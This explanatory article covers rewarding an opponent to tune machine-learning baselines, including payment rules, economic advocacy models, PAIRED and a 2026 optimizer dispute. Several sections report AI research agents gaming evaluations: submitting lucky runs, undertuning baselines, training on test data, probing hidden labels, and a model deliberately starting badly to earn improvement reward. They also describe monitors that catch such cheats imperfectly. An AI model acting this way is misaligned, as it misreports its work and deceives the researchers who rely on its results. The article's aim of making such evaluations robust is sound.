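# Giving the baseline to an opponent: independent adversarial tuning in machine-learning research

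## Why a research result depends on who tunes the baseline

In machine-learning research, a baseline is the existing method with which researchers compare a new one. A paper that proposes a better way to train a model, or to recommend films, usually supports its claim with a table in which the new method scores higher than the baseline. The gap between the scores depends both on how good the new method is and on how hard someone worked to get a good score from the baseline. The person who does that work usually hopes the new method will win. Independent adversarial tuning is a proposal to put a different person, team or AI system in charge of the baseline and reward them for making it win.

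### Configurations, tuning and held-out tests

Most methods have hyperparameters, which are settings that somebody must choose before training starts. One complete choice of these settings is a configuration. An optimizer, for example, is the rule that updates a model's weights (the numbers a model learns) during training. The usual baseline optimizer for language models is AdamW. Its hyperparameters include the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and the weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) searched over eight hyperparameters for AdamW. They tried a grid of values for one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the model's error by more than a fixed threshold, and repeated this until no change helped. This kind of search is called tuning, and a side's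 tuning budget is the number of trials, computing time or working hours it may use for the search.

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in a published AdamW recipe that several earlier papers had used as their baseline, and training ran up to twice as fast. Papers had claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW for many new optimizers, but the speedups have been smaller in careful re-tests. Giving both optimizers identical settings does not help either. The best weight decay for Lion, a newer optimizer, is about 0.6, against about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them.

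A tuner who tries two hundred configurations and keeps the one with the highest score has selected partly for a good configuration and partly for a lucky run. Researchers therefore set aside held-out test data, which they use only for the final score and never for training or tuning. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) makes the general point that the more runs a search ranks, the more likely it is that the winner's score overstates its quality.

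Research agents, AI systems that propose, run and analyse experiments with little human help, have already made this mistake. In InnovationEval, a test of such agents by the research group Epoch AI, agents launched many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. According to the summary in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), little of the improvement they claimed remained once that selection was removed.

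### Rewarding an agent for its margin

A margin over a baseline is a convenient reward for a research agent because a computer can calculate it without anyone reading the agent's paper. A developer can use it for selection by generating many ideas, running them all, keeping those that beat the baseline and asking for variations on them. The developer can also use it for reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

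In one task from *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed ways to improve a procedure for training a small model on mathematics problems. Automated software coded and ran 50 ideas per round, and ideas that beat the baseline's 48.0% accuracy went into the prompt for later rounds. The best idea reached 69.4%. A language model later classified this idea as hyperparameter tuning, a category for changes that the baseline's existing settings already allowed. The label is debatable, since the winning recipe also dropped two standard ingredients of the baseline algorithm. But if the label is right, anyone who tuned the baseline's own code hard enough could have gained much of the 21-point margin. Some of the 69.4% may also be luck, because it was measured on the same validation data used to guide the search.

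Si and colleagues used raw accuracy as the reward for reinforcement learning, without subtracting the baseline. With a fixed baseline this choice hardly matters, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the ranking of successful ideas.

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent four hours to rewrite the training algorithm in a research repository, then scores the result with an evaluator hidden from the agent. A score of 0 means the model carries no information about the task, 0.1 is the score of the repository's original algorithm, which serves as the baseline, and 1.0 is the best attainable value. The paper calls this baseline the strictest available because it runs on the same hardware and under the same time limit as the agent's code. But the baseline does not get the four hours of improvement that the agent's code gets, so the comparison does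 not control for tuning effort.

Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning procedure alone and adjusted settings such as hyperparameters, running budgets and model capacity. They averaged 0.126, above the baseline's 0.1. An agent in training would be rewarded for that excess without having designed a better algorithm.

When the developer fixes the baseline, an agent can't weaken it. An agent that writes a whole paper also chooses and runs the baseline, which makes the incentive worse. Raising the method under test by one point requires an idea that works, while leaving the baseline one point below what it could reach only requires stopping its tuning early, and the reward is the same. Reinforcement learning will therefore strengthen whatever habits produce weak baselines, whether or not the agent represents them as cheating. Choosing a weak baseline works as well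 as undertuning a strong one. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a review of agent-written papers, reports that many of them compared their methods mainly with older or easier baselines.

A weak baseline can inflate a result severalfold. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a project on measuring how well agents tune the software that serves language models, includes a case in which optimized code ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting file and 2.03 times as fast as an honest baseline. The honest baseline was therefore about 5.2 times as fast as the naive file, and an agent rewarded on the first ratio would have received credit for that difference without producing it. The project's alarm quarantines any speedup above tenfold, which catches this case but would let through a threefold speedup over a sloppy baseline.

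None of this requires dishonesty. Researchers work harder on their own methods. They know the quirks, notice when something isn't working, and look for a bug when the score is poor, whereas a competing method's poor score looks to them like a finding. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) examines why new methods do worse in later comparisons by other people. One of its examples is leaving competing methods at their default settings, which researchers can choose to do at the planning stage, before they have seen any result.

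The developers of Malena, a system that runs machine-learning projects autonomously, conceded this worry in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) and described the work they had put into three rival systems. They had run every system with its language model at maximum reasoning effort, a convention that seemed reasonable but weakened one of the baselines. When they cut the effort to medium for one rival paired with one particular model, the number of solution attempts it completed per run more than tripled, from 18.5 to 62.8. They adopted the medium setting, but a team that had not tried it would have reported the weaker result in good faith.

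An agent's bias can come from habit as well as reward. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) reports that research agents working on a telecom search system defaulted to tuning standard hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, when they had no explicit guidance. An agent that starts from its own method will presumably spend its tuning effort on that method.

### What a measured margin is made of

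Suppose that higher scores are better and that all scores come from a held-out test, averaged over enough runs for luck to cancel. Each method has a best score, the one its best configuration would reach, and a found score, the one its tuner actually got. The gap between them is the shortfall. The true margin is the method's best score minus the baseline's best score. The measured margin, which is what appears in the paper, is the method's found score minus the baseline's. Since a found score is a best score less a shortfall,

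measured margin = (method's best − method's shortfall) − (baseline's best − baseline's shortfall)

and collecting the terms gives

measured margin = true margin + baseline's shortfall − method's shortfall.

Suppose a new method beats the baseline by one point, but its proposer has tuned the new method nearly to its limit and spent only an afternoon tuning the baseline.

| | Best score | Found score | Shortfall |
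|---|---|---|---|
| Method under test | 81 | 80 | 1 |
| Baseline | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| Difference | 1 (true margin) | 6 (measured margin) | |

The identity gives a reported advance of 1 + 6 − 1 = 6 points, five of which come from uneven tuning.

Readers of a paper see only the scores that tuning found, not how far the baseline or the new method falls short of its best achievable score. If another paper reports a better result for the same baseline, however, the baseline's shortfall is at least the difference between the two results. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, made such comparisons across 27,723 results extracted from 885 peer-reviewed papers on learning from networks of linked data. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a value that another paper had already published for the same method. That figure somewhat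 overstates the problem, because the average paper contributes about 31 results, any one of which could put it in the count, and the best value in a whole literature is partly due to luck. Ritzert also warns that the extraction software may have merged results from incompatible test procedures. The severity of the shortfalls is harder to explain away. In 38.5% of cases, substituting the better value closed at least half the gap between the method and the best result on record for that dataset.

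Tuning the baseline harder can also distort the comparison, as the identity shows. If someone tunes the baseline in the table all the way to 80 while the method under test stays at 80, the measured margin is zero, which hides a real one-point advance. If the proposer had tuned the method less thoroughly and stopped at 78, the baseline would have appeared to win by two. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of errors in both directions, since an unfair baseline can make a good method look weak, and it recommends tuning both sides with comparable care and stating the budget.

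The measured margin is correct when both methods fall short of their best scores by the same amount, even if that amount isn't zero. If both fell four points short, the reported scores would be 77 and 76, and the one-point margin would be correct. Tuning both methods with comparable care is a sensible way to aim for this, but the same number of trials can leave very different shortfalls when one method has two sensitive settings and the other has eight.

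### Giving the baseline to an opponent

The remedy is to have the baseline tuned by someone who gains when it does well. A proposer tunes the method under test, and a baseline advocate, which may be a person, a team or another AI agent, tunes the baseline. A judge fixes the rules, reruns both entries on a held-out test and computes the margin between them. The payment rules reward the proposer for a large margin and the advocate for a small one, so the advocate loses money or reward by neglecting the baseline, whereas before nobody did. Some evidence suggests that such incentives work. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), a study of recommender systems, found that baselines on one standard set of film ratings had stayed misleadingly weak for years, while those from the Netflix Prize, a public contest on the same kind of data, were well calibrated. The paper's explanation is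 that researchers gain little from a good result with a known method, whereas in the contest such a result was the surest way to climb the leaderboard. Merely removing the conflict of interest may also help. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model with no method of its own to promote build baselines for 36 published scientific tasks, and it matched or beat the published method on 12 of them. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the full scheme, with rewarded opponents on both sides, so most of the evidence comes from arrangements that share only part of it.

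When an opponent tunes the baseline, the accuracy of the measured margin depends partly on how the tuning budget is divided. An established baseline's default settings reflect years of other people's experience, and the proposer may have tuned the new method for months before the contest began. A count of trials includes neither kind of effort. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) treats the tuning procedure as part of the definition of a method, which makes comparisons cleaner, but says that measuring the effort behind a new training algorithm is nearly impossible.

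Another question is whether the two sides would collude by coordinating in a way that benefits them both but makes the measured margin less accurate. For example, an advocate could secretly hold back a strong configuration in return for a share of the proposer's reward. The baseline would then be weak again, but it would appear to have been tuned independently.

The last question is whether even a well-motivated advocate will find the baseline's best configuration, including the right learning rate. If the advocate in the example above worked honestly but stopped tuning at 76, the judge would report a four-point margin for a method that is better by only one point.

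## Paying an opponent to tune the baseline: how the scheme would work

In the simplest contest, a proposer and a baseline advocate each submit one configuration to a judge. The judge has to settle the rules before anyone starts tuning, because once both sides have seen some scores, they will argue for changes that help them. The contest could run in five steps.

1. The judge publishes the task, the metric, the training and validation data, the payment rules and the code that defines the baseline. The judge also lists the changes the advocate may make to that code, sets each side's tuning budget and keeps the final test data secret.
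2. The proposer tunes the method under test while the advocate tunes the baseline. Both compare configurations on the validation data, and neither sees the other's work.
3. Each side submits one configuration and can't change it afterwards.
4. The judge trains both entries from scratch on the same hardware, with fresh random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run), and scores them on the held-out test.
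5. The judge averages each side's scores over the seeds, computes the measured margin and pays both sides.

The budget rule needs to be specific enough that an advocate could hold a judge to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a model sentence for a study of network control, in which every algorithm gets 30 validation runs across three traffic scenarios and is then tested with fixed hyperparameters on five held-out traffic seeds.

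The judge must also decide what counts as the baseline. If the rules specify one algorithm, the measured margin shows whether the new method beats that algorithm. If the advocate may enter any published method, the margin shows whether the new method beats the best older one the advocate could find. This second test is harder and usually more useful, but it needs a larger budget because the advocate has to choose among methods as well as tune them.

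Some researchers already follow parts of this protocol without an opponent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses language models to search for new game-playing algorithms, tuned all 15 outside baselines on a set of training games and froze their settings before the held-out games. During the search, however, the fixed reference was an untuned version of PUCT, a standard tree-search algorithm, so the final comparison was stricter than the one that guided the search. A baseline advocate would be most useful during the search, because a weak reference at that stage lets poor ideas survive.

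Step 2 hides each side's work from the other because a side that sees its opponent's entry benefits from a second tuning budget. Suppose the advocate reads the proposer's frozen configuration and finds a learning-rate schedule that also suits the baseline. The baseline's shortfall shrinks without using any of the advocate's own budget, while the method's shortfall doesn't change, so the measured margin falls. If the proposer goes second, the same advantage inflates the margin. Seeing the other side's score can also change how hard an advocate works, depending on how the judge pays.

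### Three ways to pay the advocate

Suppose the baseline scores 70 at its default settings, the advocate can tune it to 76, and the method under test scores 78. The proposer's reward is the measured margin, which is 8 if the advocate does nothing and 2 if the advocate tunes the baseline to 76. The judge could pay the advocate a prize of 10 for beating the method, or the negative of the measured margin, or the baseline's gain over its default score.

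| Payment rule | Pay if the baseline stays at 70 | Pay if the baseline reaches 76 | Reward for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of 10 for winning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the measured margin | −8 | −2 | 6 |
| Gain over the start | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The prize pays nothing for raising the baseline from 70 to 76, although the judge needs that improvement to report an accurate margin. Suppose a serious attempt at tuning costs the advocate the equivalent of 3 in time and computing. It is then worth making only if the chance of winning is above 30%. An advocate who puts the chance at 10% expects to gain 1 and spend 3, so it makes sense to stop at 70, and the judge then reports an eight-point margin. The prize therefore fails when the new method is better, which is also when the size of its advantage matters.

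Effort may not deter an AI agent, but the prize causes a similar problem in reinforcement learning. If every attempt loses, they all receive zero reward, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish good tuning from bad.

Economists have studied this discouragement in other contests. *Searching for evidence* (Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach, 2019) models a merger case in which a firm and a regulator look for evidence on up to three issues, and each gains only if the decision goes its way. When the regulator has much less to gain than the firm, it may not search at all. Reducing the number of issues can get the regulator to search again, because the firm's advantage shrinks, but the decision-maker then never learns about the excluded issue. A judge could likewise restrict the hyperparameters that both sides may tune, but the baseline would lose any improvement from tuning the excluded ones. Changing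 the payment rule would sacrifice less. *Information Gatekeepers*, a laboratory experiment on adversaries who pay to gather evidence, found a similar pattern, with people gathering more when their own costs were low and their opponent's were high.

A prize also gives an advocate who is winning no financial reason to keep tuning. If the method scores only 74 and the advocate knows it, a baseline that scores 75 earns the full prize, and raising it to 76 earns nothing more. An advocate who is behind has a reason to gamble. If the method scores 78, a configuration that usually scores 72 and occasionally 80 has some chance of winning, while one that consistently scores 76 has none. Averaging over many seeds makes the gamble less attractive.

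If the advocate is paid the negative of the measured margin, each point added to the baseline is worth the same whether the advocate is ahead or behind. But a good advocate can still end up with a negative reward, so a human contractor would want a fixed fee on top. With a fee of 10, the advocate earns 8 for reaching 76 and 2 for doing nothing. The pay also depends on the opposing method's score, and the same 76 would earn 12 less against a method that scores 90. When training AI advocates, a developer can correct for this by comparing several attempts against the same method.

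Paying the advocate for the baseline's gain over its starting score leaves the method's score out of the calculation. Within one contest, the method's 78 and the baseline's starting 70 are both fixed, so this rule always pays 8 more than paying minus the margin, and the two reward tuning equally. The rules stop being equivalent if the advocate can influence the starting score. An advocate who persuades the judge that the baseline starts at 60 earns 16 instead of 6 for the same final score of 76.

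A model in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned to do something very similar. It had to locate parts of objects in images, giving a first answer and then a final one. In one experiment it received an improvement reward equal to the final answer's accuracy minus the first answer's, or zero if that was negative. The accuracy of the first answers rose briefly, then collapsed towards zero as the model learned to start badly so that it could improve. The full design also rewarded good first answers and compared the final answer with another model's. In a tuning contest, the judge can guard against this more simply by running the published default configuration before the advocate is involved and using that score as the starting point.

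### Why one investigator struggles to argue both sides

A judge could avoid all this by asking one person to tune both methods. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes the classic economic argument against doing so, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates its model. A decision-maker can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. There may be evidence for A, for B, for both or for neither, and finding it takes effort that the decision-maker can't observe. Evidence for only one policy justifies choosing that policy. If the investigation turns up evidence for both or neither, the status quo is best. No outsider could verify the evidence, so a contract can't refer to it, and the decision-maker has to base pay on the decision.

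Suppose one investigator earns a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the status quo. Each search costs K and succeeds with probability x. After searching for evidence on A, the investigator considers searching on B as well. If the search on A failed, a success on B earns the bonus. If the search on A succeeded, a success on B cancels it and the bonus disappears. The second search therefore raises the chance of a bonus by

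x(1 − x) − x² = x(1 − 2x),

and the bonus has to be at least K / [x(1 − 2x)] to make the second search worthwhile. With K = 1 and x = 0.4, that is 12.5. An investigator who does both searches earns the bonus 48% of the time, so the expected payment is 6 for work that costs 2. Once x reaches one half, no bonus of any size is enough.

With two advocates, each earns a bonus only if the decision goes their way. Searching raises an advocate's chance of the bonus by x(1 − x), or 0.24, so a bonus of about 4.17 is enough to cover the search's cost of 1. Each advocate's expected pay is also 1, so the decision-maker gets both searches for 2 instead of 6.

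Laboratory subjects behaved much as the model predicts. In *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard*, Hoppe and Kusterer (2011) gave subjects two tasks in which effort on one lowered the chance of success on the other. Subjects put effort into both tasks significantly less often when one person was responsible for both than when two people had one each. A proposer who also tunes the baseline faces a sharper conflict, because every point added to the baseline reduces the proposer's measured margin, whereas the model's investigator can at least win with evidence for either policy.

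### How far the model fits tuning

The biggest difference from the economic model is that a judge can check the evidence, by running a configuration and seeing its score. In the model, pay has to depend on the decision because nobody can verify what an investigator found. Here, the judge could instead pay one tuner for the sum of the two scores, which is 154 in the example, and that tuner would have a reason to improve both.

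This weakens the case for an advocate, though it doesn't justify the usual arrangement in which the proposer tunes everything. Under a reward based on the sum, a point gained by tuning an old method earns as much as a point gained by a new idea. A developer who wants to reward new ideas has to subtract the baseline's score from somebody's reward, and whoever receives that reward should not tune the baseline. A neutral tuner, separate from the proposer and paid for the sum, would meet this condition as well as an advocate would. The choice between them then depends on practical matters, such as whether an advocate searches more inventively and whether a neutral tuner knows either method well enough.

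Effort fits the model better. A judge can count trials and computing hours, but can't easily tell whether the advocate chose the trials well. An advocate could use a whole budget of 200 trials on a useless hyperparameter and barely improve the baseline. Paying for the score gives the advocate a reason to choose trials carefully.

Advocates also have reasons to hide evidence. Beniers and colleagues assume that agents can't do this, but a lawyer who finds a document that helps the other side would often prefer to keep it hidden. A decision-maker who never sees the document may choose A when the full evidence would have supported the status quo. Suppose the baseline's advocate discovers that a longer warm-up, a period of small updates at the start of training, would improve both the baseline and the proposed method. Telling the proposer would raise the method's score from 78 to 80, so the advocate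 keeps quiet and uses the longer warm-up only for the baseline. The judge then measures a lead of 2 for the method, but it would have been 4 if a neutral tuner had applied the longer warm-up to both.

Later theory shows that adding an opposed expert can leave the decision-maker worse informed. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, each expert searches less when the others search more, and a decision-maker may prefer a single biased expert to two who disagree. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, find that adding experts makes each one reveal more if hiding information is costly, but less if revealing it is costly. In the latter case, the decision-maker can be worse off even when the experts have opposite interests.

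The experts in both papers try to change someone's beliefs, whereas the judge in a tuning contest just subtracts one score from another. If the advocate is paid minus the margin, an extra point on the baseline earns the same amount whatever the proposer does, so the proposer's effort gives the advocate no reason to slacken. The lesson about costs still applies to discoveries like the longer warm-up. The judge could record every trial automatically and give both sides the records after the contest, so that revealing information would take almost no effort and hiding it would be difficult. The next contest would then start with better settings for both methods.

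Beniers and colleagues also compare advocates who search at the same time with advocates who take turns. If both search at once and one finds evidence early, the other may give up, because the best remaining outcome is the status quo. The decision-maker therefore has to pay for the status quo too, and both advocates earn more than their work costs. If one advocate goes first, the decision-maker can set the other's pay after seeing the result, which removes the excess pay. But the process takes longer, or each side gets less time to search.

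The same paper describes an earlier model, by Rotemberg and Saloner, in which a firm's production department looks for evidence only if the sales department has found some. A judge can save effort in the same way by first comparing the tuned method with the baseline at its default settings and calling in the advocate only if the method wins, since a method that loses to an untuned baseline would also lose to a tuned one. This could spare a developer who screens thousands of ideas most of the cost of advocacy, provided that the advocate still can't copy from the method's entry.

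### The antagonist in PAIRED

An early machine-learning system used a rewarded opponent to estimate how well an agent could have done. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues wanted to train an agent on mazes generated by a program. Random mazes tend to lack interesting structure, and a program rewarded when the agent fails can simply build mazes with no path to the goal.

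Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent. An environment builder designs a maze, and two agents try to solve it: the protagonist, which the researchers want to train, and the antagonist, which is on the builder's side. The builder's reward is the regret,

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

If the maze is impossible, both agents fail and the builder earns nothing. The builder does best with mazes that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't yet. The antagonist's score is evidence of what was possible in that maze, much as the advocate's score is evidence of what the baseline can do.

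The antagonist's reward is also the regret, and the protagonist's is minus the regret. The antagonist can't change the protagonist's score within a maze, so it does best by scoring as highly as it can. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), a follow-up, accordingly describes both agents as maximizing their own scores while only the builder maximizes regret. Like the antagonist, an advocate paid minus the margin does best by making the baseline score as highly as it can.

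True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible agent, and Dennis and colleagues' definition assumes that the antagonist has trained "to optimality". In the actual algorithm, all three learn at the same time, so the antagonist usually falls short. Its shortfall comes straight off the estimate:

measured regret = true regret − antagonist's shortfall.

If the best possible score is 10 and the protagonist scores 6, the true regret is 4. An antagonist that scores 7 gives a measured regret of 1, and one that scores 5 gives −1, which wrongly suggests that the protagonist has nothing left to learn. A weak antagonist makes the protagonist look better than it is, and a weak advocate for the baseline does the same for the method under test.

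The theory has the same limit. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimizes its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the builder and the antagonist jointly respond to the protagonist as well as possible. Without that joint response, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is poor.

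In practice, the researchers let both agents attempt each maze several times, then subtracted the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best. They found that this made the builder's reward less noisy. It also partly compensates for a weak antagonist, but it can overstate regret. If both agents score 4, 6 and 8 on three attempts, the formula gives a regret of 8 − 6 = 2, even though the agents are equally good. A judge who compared an advocate's best run with a proposer's average would make the same mistake, so step 5 averages both.

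PAIRED worked well for training agents. On two difficult human-designed mazes, its agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a builder that was trained only to make them fail managed 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. These results show that the regret signal produced a useful sequence of mazes, but not that the antagonist's score was close to the best possible. An advocate's score has to be that close for the measured margin to be accurate. Dennis and colleagues tuned the competing methods themselves, giving each an equal search over the shared hyperparameters.

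Later systems still mostly aim to generate tasks at the right difficulty, but they check in other ways that a task is possible. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one language model writes tasks and another attempts each several times. The task writer gets a higher reward for a lower success rate, but only if at least one attempt succeeds and at least one fails. An impossible task therefore brings no reward, and no antagonist is needed. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had a research agent build benchmarks for other agents and warned that an agent judged only by others' failures could make the tasks impossible. Their software accepts a benchmark only if the agent's own reference solution scores at least 0.9. They also mention SPADE, a 2026 system that trains a task writer on a regret signal based on hints.

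All of these reward an agent for finding suitable tasks. No published system from 2025 or 2026 appears to pay an agent for strengthening the baseline in a research comparison. Some research systems have an agent that critiques the work. In Glia, one of the systems that Akhbari describes, a supervisor questions a researcher agent and points out neglected directions. But the supervisor has no tools, so it can't run a better baseline even if it suspects one exists.

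### How an advocate could cheat

An advocate has as much reason to exaggerate the baseline's score as a proposer has to exaggerate the method's. An exaggerated baseline score makes the method's margin too small, and a good idea may look worthless. The judge therefore has to apply the same checks to both sides.

Fitting the test is the more familiar kind of cheating. Akhbari describes research agents that ran many seeds privately and reported only the best, and others that worked out a hidden answer by submitting each possible label and seeing which scored higher. In the examples collected by Li and colleagues, one agent added the held-out test set to its training data, repeating it up to ten times. Another knew that the test contained equal numbers of each class and forced its predictions to match. Using fresh seeds removes the benefit of privately searching for a lucky run. Keeping the test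 data secret, and releasing no scores until both entries are frozen, prevents agents from using scores to work out the labels or training on test examples. An advocate can still exploit a regularity that the test data share with the validation data, such as the balance of classes.

Reading the advocate's records is a poor substitute for these precautions. Li and colleagues tested whether language models could find the cheating commands in 169 records of research agents' work. The median record had 264 commands, of which one was part of a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cheats and false alarms. The researchers had inserted the cheats in 128 of the records, so the score may not apply exactly to cheats that agents devise themselves. A judge can greatly reduce the problem by accepting only a list of hyperparameter values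 and running them in the judge's own copy of the baseline's code, so that the advocate has nowhere to put a stolen answer.

That restriction also limits a subtler way to cheat, altering the baseline until it contains the new method. Suppose the new method is the baseline plus a weighted extra term in its training objective. An advocate who may edit the code could add the same term to the baseline, call its weight a new hyperparameter, and tune it. The baseline would then reach 78 and the measured margin would be zero, even though the new term improves the score by two points.

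A measure of code similarity could help to detect this. *JANUS* (2026) compares research agents' programs with human-written baselines to check whether the agents score well by reproducing strong existing solutions. It counts the short fragments of code that two programs share and divides by the number of distinct fragments across both. A judge could use the same measure to see whether an edited baseline had moved from its original code towards the method under test. But a new method may differ from the baseline by a single line, so copying it would barely change the similarity, and an advocate could write the same idea in different code.

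Banning all edits to the baseline would be too strict, because it may have a bug or lack a standard component that every recent implementation includes. The judge could allow anything published before a fixed date and exclude anything taken from the proposer's work. People could still disagree about how to apply that rule when the new method closely resembles an older one, as in a June 2026 dispute over the optimizers Muon and Shampoo.

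## Muon against Shampoo, June 2026: a rival retunes the comparison

In June 2026, a public dispute over two optimizers resembled a contest between a proposer and a baseline advocate. Keller Jordan, the author of the Muon optimizer, reported that an older one, Shampoo, needed 23% more steps to train the same small language model. Rohan Anil, who had worked on Shampoo, replied that it was undertuned in the comparison. He spent about a day retuning it and cut the difference to 1.5%. Konstantin Mishchenko, another optimization researcher, then retuned Muon and widened the gap again. Nobody had appointed Anil as Shampoo's advocate or promised to pay him for each step he saved, and both sides were defending their reputations.

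### A benchmark that counts steps

The benchmark is part of modded-nanogpt, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. The main contest measures training time, but Track 3 counts training steps. A step is one update of the model's weights after processing a batch of text. The rules fix the model, the data and the batch size. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), an AI company's account of letting its agents compete on the track, contestants may change the optimizer and related settings such as the learning rate, its schedule, the weight decay and the initialization (the weights' starting values).

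The goal is to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. The loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in text it has not trained on. A model that always spread its probability evenly over about 27 tokens, one of them correct, would have a loss of 3.28. According to the contest's page, *modded nanogpt*, the organizers chose 3.28 to match Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

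Most descriptions of the track give the model's size as 124 million weights, the same as that GPT-2 model, but Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) count 162 million in *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models*. The difference is about the size of a second table of token vectors, so the model probably has separate tables for reading and predicting tokens. Each step processes 524,288 tokens, so a run of 3,325 steps uses about 1.7 billion.

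Two runs with identical settings end at slightly different losses, so the rules also specify how much evidence a claim needs. The April 2026 version, recorded in *Leaderboard*, a table of the track's starting baselines, required a single run to finish below 3.275. The average of several runs could be closer to 3.28, because averaging reduces random variation. A contestant with enough compute for ten runs can therefore claim a slightly lower step count than one with enough for only one, even if their methods are equally good.

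Counting steps favours Shampoo because the count leaves out the optimizer's extra demands. Shi and Iwasaki (2025), in *Introduction to Distributed Shampoo*, a presentation from Meta, say that it requires more memory, more computation and more complex matrix operations. According to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), Track 3 is open to methods that are slow in wall-clock time as long as they need fewer steps. Shampoo could therefore tie with Muon on this track and still take longer or cost more to run.

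### What the two optimizers do

Most of a language model's weights are arranged in rectangular grids of numbers called matrices. During training, each matrix has a gradient, a grid of the same shape that shows how the loss would change if each weight changed a little. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. A gradient usually combines a few strong directions of change with many weak ones, so this update moves the weights almost entirely along the strong ones.

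Muon makes all the directions equally strong. It first averages recent gradients, a technique called momentum, and then gives every direction in the average the same strength. Hu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization*, compare this with moving every part of a material at the same maximum speed, however hard each part is being pushed. If one direction has strength 10 and another has strength 1, the simple rule moves ten times as far along the stronger one, while Muon moves equally far along both. In symbols, any gradient G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds their strengths. Muon drops Σ and uses

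Muon's update = UVᵀ.

It does this only for the matrices in the model's hidden layers. AdamW updates everything else, including the tables of token vectors.

Shampoo evens out the directions too, but it uses the history of the gradients to do so. A complete history would record how the gradient of every weight varies with the gradient of every other weight. For a matrix of 768 rows and 768 columns, that would take a table of about 348 billion numbers. As *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) explains, Shampoo instead keeps one table for the rows and one for the columns, which in this example hold about 1.2 million numbers between them. At each step it adds GGᵀ to the row table L and GᵀG to the column table R, and then computes

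Shampoo's update = L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

Directions that have had large gradients in the past get smaller steps.

The two methods are close relatives. Suppose Shampoo kept no history and built both tables from the current gradient alone. L^(−1/4) would then equal UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, and R^(−1/4) would equal VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ. Multiplying out gives

L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4) = U Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2) Vᵀ = UVᵀ,

which is Muon's update without the momentum. Shampoo software commonly has a setting for how quickly the tables forget old gradients. An advocate who turned that setting to its extreme would get most of the way to Muon without editing any code. A rule that lets the advocate change settings but forbids borrowing from the method under test would then give two different answers about the same run.

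### How the numbers moved

In Jordan's comparison, Muon took 3,325 steps, Shampoo 4,100 and Adam 4,875. Anil got Shampoo down to 3,375, which Jordan counted as level with Muon. Anil modified the Shampoo software at first but later ran the package unmodified, which is better evidence about Shampoo as published because other people can repeat the run from a list of settings. Mishchenko then brought Muon down to 3,250.

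| | Muon | Shampoo | Muon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's comparison | 3,325 | 4,100 | 775 |
| After Anil retuned Shampoo | 3,325 | 3,375 | 50 |
| After Mishchenko retuned Muon | 3,250 | 3,375 | 125 |

These figures make it possible to fill in the identity for the measured margin, at least approximately. Shampoo is the baseline, Muon is the method under test, and the margin is the number of steps Muon saves. If 3,250 and 3,375 stand in for the best either method can do, Shampoo's shortfall in Jordan's comparison was 725 steps and Muon's was 75:

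775 = 125 + 725 − 75.

Most of the reported lead came from uneven tuning. The near-tie after Anil's work was also wrong, though by much less, because by then Muon was the less thoroughly tuned of the two:

50 = 125 + 0 − 75.

Without Mishchenko's response, readers would have concluded that the optimizers were practically equal. The true margin may also differ from 125, since someone could still find better settings for one or both.

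Jordan had called a difference of 50 steps a tie, but a few months later Xu and colleagues reported a saving of that size as a gain in efficiency. They tested their own variant of Muon on Track 3, where it took 3,200 steps, against 3,250 for the tuned Muon baseline. They ran their method eight times and the baseline ten times, so the result does not rest on a single lucky run.

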